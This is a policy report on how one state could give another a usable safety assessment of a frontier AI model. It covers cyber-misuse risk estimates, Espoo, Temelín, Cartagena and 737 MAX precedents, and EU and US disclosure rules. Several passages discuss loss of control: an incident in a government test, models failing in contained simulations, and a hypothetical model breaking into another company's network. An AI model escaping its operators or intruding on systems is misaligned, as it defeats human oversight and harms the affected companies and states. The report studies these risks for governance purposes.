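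Even the central figure needs to be labeled as a median or an average. In the example, $0.5 billion is the median, so the true value is as likely to be above it as below. The average is about $1 billion, because the high values lie much further from the median than the low ones. Both are accurate summaries of the same beliefs, but a home state that wanted to sound reassuring would quote the median.

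### Two attempts to estimate cyber misuse

One of the most detailed attempts so far comes from SaferAI, a research organisation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, the researchers multiplied together the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. They first estimated these factors for a world in which AI gives criminals no real help, using crime data, case studies and expert review. They then estimated how each factor would change if criminals had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty in two published hacking tests.

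No data link those tests to real crime, so Murray and colleagues had to rely on expert judgment. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert was asked for up to 50 estimates about one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. For every estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They discussed one another's reasons in an online workshop and then revised their answers separately. This is a version of the Delphi method, which the nuclear industry and others use when they have little data.

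The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined model became more capable. Part of the difference may be arithmetic, since a probability cannot exceed 100% but the number of attackers has no such limit. Experts should arguably be less certain when they disagree with everyone else, but some of the nine showed almost no such tendency. One expert's estimate was a third of the figure for a world without AI, which the expert may have overlooked.

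For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues replaced the experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five imaginary specialists. On the ransomware scenario, which the experts had also estimated, the model's probabilities were on average within 6% of theirs. Its quantities were up to 70% lower, and its estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes less than a tenth of theirs. The results suggest that the AI available in late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimated risk fell in the other two, partly because the model gave narrower ranges than those in the starting data, which is weak evidence about real attackers. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and a foreign ministry should follow that advice.

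Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, studied a single danger in more depth. A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself. In 2017, two worms that destroyed or locked data, WannaCry and NotPetya, did about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage. Halstead and Righetti count these as the only two such attacks since 2009 to have cost at least $1 billion, which gives a base rate of about 13% a year. Having any base rate is an advantage, but two events are so few that they are compatible with a yearly chance anywhere from about 2% to about a third.

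Halstead and Righetti asked what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write, in three months of full-time work, the powerful attack code that such worms need. Eight cybersecurity experts and 13 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests, answered the first round of their survey. Under that assumption, the median expert put the chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41%, and the median superforecaster put it at 15%. Each figure was roughly three times that group's estimate without the improvement in AI, so the groups nearly agreed on how much AI would multiply the risk but disagreed about the baseline risk. With only eight experts, replacing one or two could have changed their median noticeably.

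They also estimated the expected damage by combining each type of attacker's ability and willingness to release a worm with the likely cost. The top of each 90% interval was ten to a hundred times the bottom. When they asked directly for the total damage from such worms in a year without better AI, the median answers were $15 billion from experts and $10 billion from superforecasters. These are about ten times the historical average, and Halstead and Righetti found them implausible.

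A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, suspected that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better than building a model from test scores, particularly when the experts know more about an AI system than its scores. The respondent conceded that relying on two tests was probably the main limitation of SaferAI's approach. The worm survey gives some support to each side, because the direct answers about a single large attack fitted the historical record fairly well but those about total damage did not. Using both methods at least shows when their answers conflict.

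Estimates like these also go out of date quickly. The median expert in the survey expected AI to give hackers this ability in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. They answered before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative.

Anterola and colleagues applied the same method to biological weapons but concluded that the evidence was too limited to support a numerical estimate. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk so far. It is much weaker evidence about the risk in a future where more people can get expert help.

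### One world total, different national risks

A receiving state that read these studies would learn about risk to the world as a whole, but it also needs to know its own exposure, how good its defences are, and how much risk it is willing to accept. SaferAI's figures are for global annual harm. They assume that criminals can use all of a model's dangerous abilities, and they leave out how defenders might respond.

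Suppose the $0.5 billion in the invented example is made up as follows.

| | Attempts per year | Added chance of success | Harm per success | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home state | 40 | 0.25 points | $2 billion | $200 million |
| Receiving state | 5 | 4 points | $300 million | $60 million |
| Other countries | 55 | 0.36 points | $1.2 billion | $240 million |
| World | 100 | 0.5 points | $1 billion | $500 million |

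Criminals rarely attack the receiving state, but its companies run old software, so the model's help makes a bigger difference there. The receiving state's loss is less than a third of the home state's. But if the home state's economy is worth $20 trillion a year and the receiving state's $100 billion, the receiving state's loss is sixty times larger relative to its economy. Neither the world total nor a rating of "low" shows this, though the rating might be quite accurate for the home state.

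Insurers already make this kind of adjustment. In 2019 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, estimated the cost of an imaginary computer worm at between $85 billion and $193 billion, depending on the scenario. Halstead and Righetti explain that Lloyd's gave each industry a vulnerability score, based on past infections and the quality of its defences, and combined the scores with data on the size and industry of companies around the world. A receiving state could do the same for its own industries, and might know more about them than Lloyd's did. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes another method, based on Bayesian networks. These are diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. The paper's diagrams include defences, so a government could enter its own and recalculate the risk.

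Even a state that is rarely a target can be harmed by attacks on other states. NotPetya's makers designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine, but it still did severe harm in other countries. The home state's estimate of attempted attacks on the receiving state could therefore be correct and still leave out much of the risk.

How much risk to tolerate is a political choice, and no standard exists for it. California's law on frontier AI uses a threshold of $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI tracks abilities that could cause more than $100 billion in damage. For a country with a $100 billion economy, those thresholds equal 1% and 100% of a year's income. In the invented example, the added harm has about a 27% chance of exceeding $1 billion a year. Two governments that agreed on every number could still reasonably disagree about whether to accept that risk.

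A yearly average can also hide the worst case. An extra $1 billion attack every two years and a 1-in-200 chance each year of a $100 billion disaster both average $0.5 billion a year. A small country could recover from the first but perhaps not from the second. Murray and colleagues accept that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance of harm above a certain size, and that experts find such extreme events hard to estimate.

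The estimate also depends on how the event is defined. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the same AI system can seem to pose a low risk if the event is harm from one interaction, and a high risk if it is harm from any interaction in a year. If each conversation with a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a disaster, and people have a billion conversations a year, a home state could truthfully report either the one-in-a-billion chance per conversation or the roughly 63% chance of at least one disaster in the year.

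### Loss of control has no base rate

The formula does not work well for loss of control. Researchers can count past worms and ransomware attacks, but no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe by escaping its operators, so researchers have no historical rate to start from. Even "attempts" is hard to define when the attacker is the model. The Mythos 5 incident is useful evidence, but nobody knows how often conditions like those of AISI's test occur in ordinary use.

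*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) examines the evidence for and against each of several properties that an AI model would need for loss of control, and describes the overall evidence as making the danger "weakly plausible". It does not combine the findings into a single probability estimate, because no validated model shows how the properties work together or whether having all of them would be enough.

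*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) combines observations of a model's behaviour into a score for how close the model is to conditions in which loss of control could emerge. Models with higher scores failed more often in contained simulations, with a correlation of 0.57. This could help a receiving state compare two models, since GPT-5.2 failed less often in the study than the similarly capable Gemini 3 Pro. But the score is not a yearly probability, and the simulations may not resemble the situations that matter most.

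Asking experts doesn't settle the matter either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 1,321 AI researchers' estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, such as human extinction. The median was 5%, but the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Language models' answers varied much less and were mostly between about 4% and 16%. Their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because they learned from much of the same text. Jackson and colleagues add in their workshop paper that using AI systems to estimate the risk from AI is circular, and that more capable systems might bias their answers. A receiving state would have particular reason to object if the estimate came from the developer's own model.

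### Numbers or ranked words

Supporters of numerical estimates argue that people can compare them and hold somebody to them. SaferAI's methodology paper notes that US aviation regulators require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers anywhere can check a design against that limit, and two governments can discuss whether it is strict enough. The quantitative safety cases that IDAIS calls for would need figures of this kind. Numbers also help to locate a disagreement. Two states that disagree about whether a risk is "moderate" may not know why, but if one expects 100 attacks a year and the other 1,000, they know what to investigate.

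The methodology paper also argues that others can see when a numerical prediction is wrong. If a developer predicts that its model will increase damage tenfold and nothing happens, a reviewer can ask what went wrong. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to show to be wrong. The argument is convincing for large and frequent harms, though the available data would reveal only big mistakes. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so an extra $0.5 billion could not be detected in the total.

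The argument is weaker for rare disasters. If a developer correctly puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year, there is about a 90% chance of ten years without one. If the true risk were 5% a year, that chance would still be about 60%. The receiving state could not show that the developer's estimate was too low until it was too late to act.

Critics worry most about false precision. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe were sceptical of very detailed models, because the detail can give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. Small changes in uncertain inputs can change the conclusion, and no one has been able to check the models against the catastrophes they are meant to predict. Some of these doubts come from people who build such models, since Murray and others from SaferAI co-wrote the paper. Halstead and Righetti also acknowledge that people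 may put too much weight on a number once they have it. That seems quite likely in diplomacy, where a minister may remember "$0.5 billion" but forget the range around it.

Ranked words avoid false precision by being vague, so "low" may mean one in a hundred to the sender and one in a million to the reader. Words can also be biased, because the people who choose them rely on the same uncertain judgements that numerical estimates do. A home state that wants to avoid an argument would probably prefer "low", because nobody can prove it wrong.

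A reasonable middle course is to give a range and state the assumptions behind it. In the invented example, the home state could write that the model would add between $75 million and $3.4 billion a year to worldwide losses from one type of attack, with 90% confidence. It would add that this assumes between about 33 and 300 attempts a year, no theft of the weights, no improvement in defences, and independent errors. The receiving state could then replace any assumptions that do not fit its own situation. Where even this is too exact, broad bands can help. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes such "semi-quantitative" methods, which attach numbers to verbal categories. For instance, "low" could mean an annual chance of between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000.

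Several separate estimates are better than one. Climate scientists and weather forecasters routinely combine different models, and Jackson and colleagues recommend the same for AI. If the estimates agree, a reader can be somewhat more confident in them, and if they differ, the reader can look for the assumption that caused the difference. Different models may also rank the same safeguard as most helpful even when their estimates of total damage differ.

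The home state should also say whether its range covers all the ways the model could do harm. Jackson and colleagues warn that many current estimates are in effect lower bounds, because researchers have modelled only some of the possible scenarios. A receiving state needs an upper bound to decide whether it is safe, so it could be badly misled if it took a figure for one type of attack as the total risk from the model.

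The evidence may not support even a range of probabilities for loss of control. A home state could instead report which of the properties necessary for loss of control its testers had found and how good the evidence was for each, and state that it had no basis for estimating a probability.

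## What happened when states exchanged safety assessments in other fields?

For decades, governments have sent one another safety assessments of power stations, genetically modified organisms and aircraft. The receiving states usually learned enough to ask good questions. They had the most effect when they could also run their own tests or keep the product out of their territory.

### What a neighbour receives under the Espoo Convention

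Appendix II of the Espoo Convention lists the minimum contents of an environmental assessment. The home state describes the project and its purpose, the reasonable alternatives (including, where appropriate, not building it), the surroundings it may affect, the likely effects and their significance, and the measures that would reduce them. It must also state its methods of prediction, its assumptions and data, and any gaps in knowledge or uncertainties it found. It adds a summary for non-specialists and, where appropriate, an outline of how it will monitor the project. A sceptical neighbouring state will probably find the assumptions and gaps most useful, because it can seldom repeat the whole study but can check whether the assumptions hold on its own side of the border.

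Article 2(8) contains a broad exception that lets a state apply its own laws and practices to protect information whose disclosure would harm industrial and commercial secrecy or national security. Unlike the International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles, the convention does not require a state that withholds such information to provide as much information as it can.

Authorities and the public in the affected neighbouring state can comment on the assessment. The home state must consider their comments and the outcome of the consultations, then send the neighbour its final decision with reasons. The neighbour cannot veto the project. According to IAIA, the two states should also decide whether to study the project's effects after it is built.

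### Temelín: 29 questions about one power station

Austria, which operates no nuclear power stations, objected to the Czech Republic's new one at Temelín, near their border. In December 2000 the two governments met at Melk in Austria and agreed to hold technical talks, with the European Commission as go-between. The talks went well beyond what Espoo requires. Experts from the three sides met in Vienna to list Austria's concerns, heard the Czech answers in Prague and at the plant itself, and held a final joint meeting in Brussels in May 2001. According to the European Commission's *Working Paper Summarising the Outcome of the Expert Mission with Trilateral Participation* (2001), they discussed 29 issues, of which they closed nine, left ten to the regular talks between the two countries, and referred ten major ones for further review.

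One unresolved issue concerned valves that release steam from the plant. Austria's experts feared that a valve could stick open if a mixture of steam and water rushed through it during an accident, which could lead to a large release of radioactivity. The Czech side explained that engineers had tested similar valves and extended the results to Temelín's, following a method from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. But the companies involved kept the detailed test data and their testing philosophy secret, so the Austrians could not check whether the tests had covered the right conditions. Some of them remained seriously concerned, and the secrecy probably made it harder to persuade them.

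Austria and the Czech side disagreed about the reactor's pressure vessel, the steel container around the core, but secrecy was not the main obstacle. Both sides knew that the Czech operator had started the first reactor without a full analysis of whether sudden cooling could crack the vessel. The operator was using simplified limits on pressure and temperature, which the Czech side considered very conservative. Austria held that all the relevant codes required proof of the vessel's strength before the reactor started. Both sides understood that the full analysis would follow within five years.

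The talks had some effect. The Czech side explained its plans for the full analysis and for further inspections of the plant, and the EU was setting up a peer review to follow up some of the open issues. But the Czech authority still saw no need for the extra isolation valves that Austria wanted. Nobody in the talks could rule on who was right, because the Commission's role was to help the two sides exchange information, not to judge the plant's safety. Austria also had an advantage that most receiving states lack, because it was already an EU member and the Czech Republic was applying to join.

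Austria still reviews Czech nuclear plans. *Fachstellungnahme Neue Kernkraftanlage SMR am Standort Temelin* (2025), by Austria's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, examines a proposal for a new small reactor at Temelín. The first document in such a procedure contains little detail. The one for another Czech site, Tušimice, describes four possible reactor models and leaves the environmental effects to a later report (Umweltbundesamt, 2025). A notice sent before a developer trains an AI model would contain similarly little detail.

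### Astravets: a complete report that did not justify the choice

Lithuania had much less success with Belarus, which built a nuclear power station at Astravets, about 50 kilometres from Vilnius. Lithuania complained to the committee that monitors compliance with the Espoo Convention. After nearly two years, in April 2013, the committee found that Belarus had chosen the site before informing Lithuania, according to *The Espoo Convention's Implementation Committee Finds That Belarus Breached the International Convention*, from Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Two months later Belarus sent Lithuania a report of about 1,000 pages. The Lithuanian translation was poor and apparently confused power plants with botanical plants.

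The convention's members later found that Belarus had broken the rules when it began construction. They asked it to seek an independent assessment of the site from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), as NucNet's *Belarus Nuclear Plant In Non-Compliance With Espoo Convention* reports. A further decision was due at a meeting in Minsk in June 2017, but the members postponed it, according to the Lithuanian delegation's *Non-compliance case concerning the Ostrovets nuclear power plant*, a note to other EU governments. In February 2019 they decided that Belarus had also violated the convention in choosing the site. According to the main finding, quoted in Charter 97's *Belarus Recognized As Offender Of ESPOO Convention When Constructing NPP*, the documents mentioned alternative sites and the criteria for choosing between them, but did not contain enough information to justify choosing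 Astravets.

An assessment can therefore cover a required topic without supporting the decision. An AI developer could, for example, list the safeguards it considered without explaining why it chose a weaker one.

Belarus rejected the criticism at the 2019 meeting, according to *Belarus urges to prevent political manipulation of Espoo Convention instruments* from BelTA, its state news agency. The plant's first reactor began supplying electricity in 2020. The Espoo Convention's members have since unanimously reaffirmed the violations and noted that Belarus had made insufficient progress, according to *Parties to the Espoo Convention have unanimously reaffirmed Belarus's violations* from Lithuania's Ministry of Environment. Belarus and Lithuania still sent the convention's Implementation Committee yearly reports for 2022–2023 and commented on each other's. Lithuania obtained a formal record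 that it was right about the procedure, but the plant was not moved.

### What the Pulp Mills judgment left open

Argentina took a similar dispute to the International Court of Justice after Uruguay authorised two pulp mills on the river that forms their border. In its judgment, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the Court found that Uruguay had breached its duty to cooperate with Argentina and the joint river commission while planning the mills, but had not breached its duty to protect the environment by authorising the one that was built. The Court treated its finding of a breach as a sufficient remedy, so the mill kept operating.

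The judgment made environmental assessment a duty under general international law wherever an industrial project may do significant harm across a border. McIntyre's *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law*, a legal analysis of the case, treats notifying the neighbour as part of the care a state must take to prevent such harm. But the Court left the contents of an assessment to each state, as the Climate Litigation Database notes, and the Court repeated this position in 2025. Argentina had pointed to guidelines from the UN Environment Programme. The Court replied that they were not binding and in any case listed no minimum contents, since they recommended only that the detail be proportionate to the likely effects.

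The Court could still judge the pollution because the river commission had set limits for most pollutants. Neither the commission nor Argentina had set a limit for total phosphorus, so the Court used Uruguay's. If a state complained about a foreign AI model, the only standard available could likewise be that of the model's home state.

### Nuclear reports that every member can question

Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, each member reports on how it meets its obligations, and the others question it in writing and then in person. *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), from the French nuclear regulator ASNR, describes this as a peer review every three years. The reports cover a country's laws, regulator and safety measures, but do not include a full safety case for each reactor. Under Article 17, a country near a planned plant also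 has the right to ask for the information it needs to make its own assessment of the likely safety impact on its territory. This is very close to what a receiving state would want from an AI assessment.

According to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026), national reports for the latest round were due on 1 September 2025, questions by 15 December and answers by 16 March 2026, before a two-week meeting in Vienna in April. The 98 members put 5,481 written questions to one another, an average of about 56 per country. They answered 5,246 on time and 156 late, and left 79 unanswered. A response rate of almost 99% is impressive for a treaty with no penalties, but it doesn't measure the quality of the answers.

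Participation was much less even. Thirteen members sent no report, and eleven sent theirs late, including China, which has one of the world's largest fleets of reactors. Thirty-three members asked no questions, including all thirteen that sent no report. Most of the 33 have no nuclear power stations, so they may have few specialists who can read a foreign report critically. They may also have had other priorities.

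In Vienna the members split into seven groups, each with a mix of large nuclear countries, small ones and countries with no plants. The groups identified 164 challenges and 57 suggestions for improvement, and members are supposed to explain in their next reports what they did about them. The groups used different evaluation methods and reached different kinds of results, despite checklists meant to prevent this. Each group adopted its reports on countries by consensus, and since the country under review belongs to the group, very harsh findings are unlikely.

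The convention protects national security information and trade secrets, and keeps discussions of the reports confidential. The reports themselves are more open, with twelve on the IAEA's website at the time of the meeting and the rest due to follow 90 days later unless the country objected. Keeping the discussions confidential probably helps officials speak frankly, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a weak answer drew criticism.

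Russia's occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant led to a dispute over which state may report on it. The *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) rejected Russia's attempt to report on the plant and argued that only Ukraine was entitled to do so. Ukraine, however, did not have effective control of the plant. An AI developer's home state would be in a similar position if someone stole a model's weights.

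### Genetically modified organisms: a right to refuse

The Cartagena Protocol, adopted in 2000, gives the receiving state more power than the other treaties do. It covers living organisms genetically modified using modern biotechnology. The exporting state must notify the importing state, or require the exporter to do so, before the first shipment of an organism meant for release into the environment, such as seed for planting. It must also make the exporter legally responsible for the accuracy of the information.

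The importing state has 90 days to acknowledge the notification and 270 days to decide. It can approve the import, attach conditions, prohibit it or ask for more information, and time spent waiting for an answer does not count towards the deadline. Silence does not count as consent under the *2000 Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Centre for International Law, 2000). The importing state can, however, tell the exporter in advance that the import may proceed without written consent after at least 90 days. These rules give the exporter a strong reason to answer questions, which Belarus did not have at Astravets.

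The importing state must base its decision on a risk assessment, which it can require the exporter to carry out and the notifier to pay for. This helps a poor country with the cost, but the country still has to judge a study by the company that wants to sell the seed. The treaty's preamble acknowledges that many countries, particularly developing ones, have limited capabilities to cope with the risks.

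The protocol also lets an importing state act to avoid or minimise the potential harm from an organism when scientists do not know enough about how great that harm could be. An annex adds that a lack of knowledge should not necessarily be taken to indicate a particular level of risk, an absence of risk or an acceptable risk. A similar rule would be useful for AI, because a developer that never tested for a danger could otherwise report that it had found no evidence of that danger.

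On secrecy, the protocol is more precise than Espoo. Article 21, reproduced in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, lets the notifier mark information as confidential but requires it to justify this on request. The importing state can disagree, though it must consult the notifier before it discloses anything. It must protect confidential information as well as it protects that of its own producers, and may not use it commercially without written consent. Four items can never be confidential:

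- the name and address of the notifier
- a general description of the organism
- a summary of the risk assessment
- any methods and plans for emergency response

As an exception to this list, the importing state must keep commercial and industrial information secret if the notifier withdraws its notification, even where the two disagree about whether the information is confidential. This protects a company that decides not to sell, but it could also keep other countries from learning about a problem that made the company withdraw.

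Such a list sets a minimum that the sender cannot negotiate down, but a summary can still omit the most important result. At Temelín, the rule would have guaranteed the Austrians a summary of the risks from the valves, but not the test data they lacked.

Grain for food, animal feed or processing comes under looser rules. A state that approves a modified crop for domestic use must tell the others within 15 days, through an online exchange called the Biosafety Clearing-House. They can ask for more information and restrict imports under their own laws. The delay does little harm because grain takes time to ship, whereas a new AI model can have users in a hundred countries on the day of its release. The United States, which grows more modified crops than any other country, has never joined the protocol, so member states rely on their own laws when they import American crops.

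### The 737 MAX: what recognition missed

Aviation regulators often rely on one another's work. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an American aircraft, its European counterpart, EASA, *validates* it under an agreement in force since 2011. EASA checks selected parts of the certification and accepts the FAA's findings on the rest.

EASA's review of the Boeing 737 MAX concentrated on the main new features it had been told about, difficult points of compliance, and differences between European and American rules. The agency looked closely at the new engines, the cockpit displays and the electronically controlled spoilers on the wings, but not at MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains that nobody had adequately pointed out to the agency that MCAS was new or critical. EASA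 approved the aircraft in March 2017, the same month as the FAA. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and after false readings it forced down a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people.

The FAA did not understand MCAS well either. After the crashes, it invited experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, including China's, to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing and did not know enough about MCAS. Boeing had made the system much more aggressive during development without updating some of the certification documents. The documents were extensive and fragmented, and none of those submitted to the FAA evaluated MCAS as a complete function, so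 EASA might have missed the danger even if it had received all of them.

An AI assessment could fail in the same way. The home state would rely on the developer, and the receiving state would rely on the home state, so an early mistake could pass through both reviews. The receiving state's approval would add little if its officials had read only what the home state chose to highlight.

The review is also a useful precedent for access to sensitive records. Its team, which included Chinese officials, spent two weeks studying compliance documents held by Boeing, one of America's most important manufacturers. Boeing and the FAA agreed to this only after two crashes, when they badly needed other countries to trust the aircraft again.

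Foreign regulators then acted on their own judgement. China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, and EASA grounded it on 12 March. The FAA followed on 13 March. Boeing's *Changes to the 737 MAX / Validation* explains that the FAA's later approval of Boeing's changes applied only to airlines under its jurisdiction, and that other authorities made their own decisions.

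EASA spent more than 20 months on its review. It audited Boeing and the supplier of the flight control computer, and had its own pilots fly the aircraft and test failures in simulators. Some of their results differed from those in Boeing's documents. The review also found that damage to one bundle of wires could make the aircraft's tail surface move without a command, a risk the original certification should have eliminated. EASA required Boeing to separate the wires. It prohibited certain precision approaches because its simulator tests did not fully support them. In one autopilot calculation, it increased the time pilots were assumed to need to notice a problem from half a second to one second. Boeing also agreed to make the sensor data more reliable, starting with a later version of the aircraft.

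The 737 MAX case also affected EASA's oversight of other aircraft. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that the 2011 agreement had gradually reduced the agency's involvement in projects approved by the FAA, and that EASA would now take a more independent role, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). Aviation Week's *The Growing Regulatory Divide From The 737 MAX's Return* cites EASA's concerns about Boeing's next large aircraft, the 777X, as early evidence of this change.

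### How far the precedents apply to AI

Exchanges about AI would raise much the same disputes over secrecy and trust. A developer would want to withhold test data, as the valve companies did, and a receiving state would worry about what a summary left out. But the older exchanges also relied on agreed test methods, physical objects and fairly slow change, all of which are present to a lesser degree in AI.

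Agreed methods narrowed the disputes even when they did not end them. Austrian and Czech engineers could argue about whether a valve met a published American standard or whether an analysis followed the IAEA's guidelines. Government AI testers have only begun to write such standards, so a receiving state would often have to argue about how to measure a danger before arguing about the danger itself. The peer reviews of nuclear safety suggest that agreeing on methods takes a long time, since members still assess one another inconsistently after ten review meetings.

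A nuclear power station stays in one place, so Austrian experts could visit Temelín and everyone could work out which countries lay downwind. Visiting a data centre reveals almost nothing about what an AI model can do, although an inspector could check how well the developer protects the model's weights. Nearly every country could also claim to be affected by the model.

Refusing an import gives a country less protection when the product is an AI model than when it is seeds or aircraft. When Europe grounded the 737 MAX, the aircraft could no longer crash there. If Kenya blocked an American model, a criminal in a third country could still use it to attack a Kenyan bank, and Kenya's own security teams could not use it to defend the bank. Refusal would still cost the developer some sales, but few receiving states have a market large enough for this to matter much.

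AI also changes faster than the technologies in these other fields. The Cartagena Protocol gives an importing state 270 days to decide. In 2025, OpenAI's models nearly tripled their score on a hacking exercise in about a third of that time. The 737 MAX showed that even a five-year certification can fall behind the software it covers. At Temelín, the parties could accept waiting up to five years for the full analysis of the pressure vessel because steel ages slowly and the operator could test samples in the meantime. If an AI developer promised a missing safety test within five years, hardly anyone would still be using the model when the results arrived.

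## What would the file have to contain for another state to judge the risk?

Austria could argue about the valves at Temelín because it knew how the Czech side had assessed them, but it could not settle the argument without the test data. A state that receives a file on an AI model would likewise need to know how the model was assessed and have the test data. It would also need to know how well the developer protects the weights and what would make the assessment out of date.

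Governments have not agreed on what the file should contain. However, the European Union and three American states have adopted rules under which developers document much of what a receiving state would want, so a home state could start from existing documents.

### What developers already have to write

The EU has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks with a significant impact on the EU market. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to comply. A company that signs its safety chapter must write a Model Report on each new model and give it to the EU's AI Office by the time the model goes on the EU market. The European Commission could begin enforcing the Act's rules for these models in August 2026, according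 to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta or DeepSeek. It lists xAI as signing only the safety chapter.

When the model is American, the AI Office is already in much the same position as a receiving state, except that the company, rather than the US government, sends the report. The company may redact the report only where national security laws require it. A White House request like the one that interrupted British testing in September would probably not justify redactions, but an export control might.

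In the United States, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect in January 2027, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a general policy for managing catastrophic risk, called a framework. With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report summarising their risk assessments and the results. They can include this report in a system card.

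Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in American law.

### Which model it is and who will use it

The file must first identify the exact version of the model. If a developer tests a model in May, trains it further in June and releases it in July under the same name, a reader who doesn't know about the June training could take the May results as evidence about the July model. The EU's Model Report must describe every version on the market or in use and explain how their safeguards and risks differ. The American transparency reports need only include basic facts, such as the release date, languages and types of output. New York also requires large developers to name three contacts for questions from its own office or "other governmental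 entities". A file should include a contact too, because a foreign specialist will almost certainly have questions.

The receiving state also needs to know who will have access to the model and whether the developer will publish the weights. Otherwise it cannot tell whether to prepare for use by a few hundred vetted companies or by anyone with an internet connection, including criminals.

Internal use also matters, because a model that is never sold can still escape control or be stolen. The European rules are weaker here. A Model Report must cover how the developer uses the model to build, oversee or test other models, but it is due only when the model goes on the market. The three American laws require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the developer set another reasonable schedule,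 but in New York the state office must agree to it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators removed these assessments from the public disclosures and made the summaries confidential. A foreign government would therefore see them only if someone passed them on.

All three laws exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk. Another country might well worry about American intelligence agencies using a model against it, but a home state is unlikely to include that risk in the file.

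### What it can do and what holds it back

Without the test conditions, a reader cannot tell whether a model is weak or was badly tested. The Code therefore requires all evaluation results that are relevant to the risk, along with the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation and, where they exist, the scores of human participants. The developer must also attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the model behaved strangely in one run out of twenty, five samples would have about a 77% chance of missing it (0.95^5). The developer must also include any runs that matter particularly for understanding a risk. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and another state would need the same right.

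The file would have to record who tried to break the safeguards, for how long and with what success. Failed attempts by two employees over an afternoon are weak evidence that the safeguards work, while months of failed attempts by outside specialists are much better evidence. Without these details, a government cannot judge whether ordinary users could access a dangerous ability. The Code requires developers to describe every safeguard and its limitations. It does not separately list attacks on the safeguards, though such tests would presumably count as relevant evaluations.

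It also requires the developer to compare the risk from the fully elicited model with the risk when the developer's safeguards and security are in place. This is especially useful to a foreign reader because the gap shows how much the receiving state depends on protection it does not control.

That protection does little if someone can steal the weights, so the file must also state which attackers the developer's security can withstand. The Code defines one class of attacker as roughly ten professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. A developer that can stop such a group might still lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service. The developer's Model Report has to describe its security goal, the measures it has taken and how they meet that goal. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes eleven company policies that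 cover the security of weights, so most leading developers have at least considered it. The American laws only require large developers to publish a description of how they protect unreleased weights.

### What has gone wrong so far

Incident records let a reader compare the developer's predictions with what happened. If the file describes a model as closely monitored, but its operators took three weeks to notice that it had broken into another company's network, the reader should trust the monitoring less.

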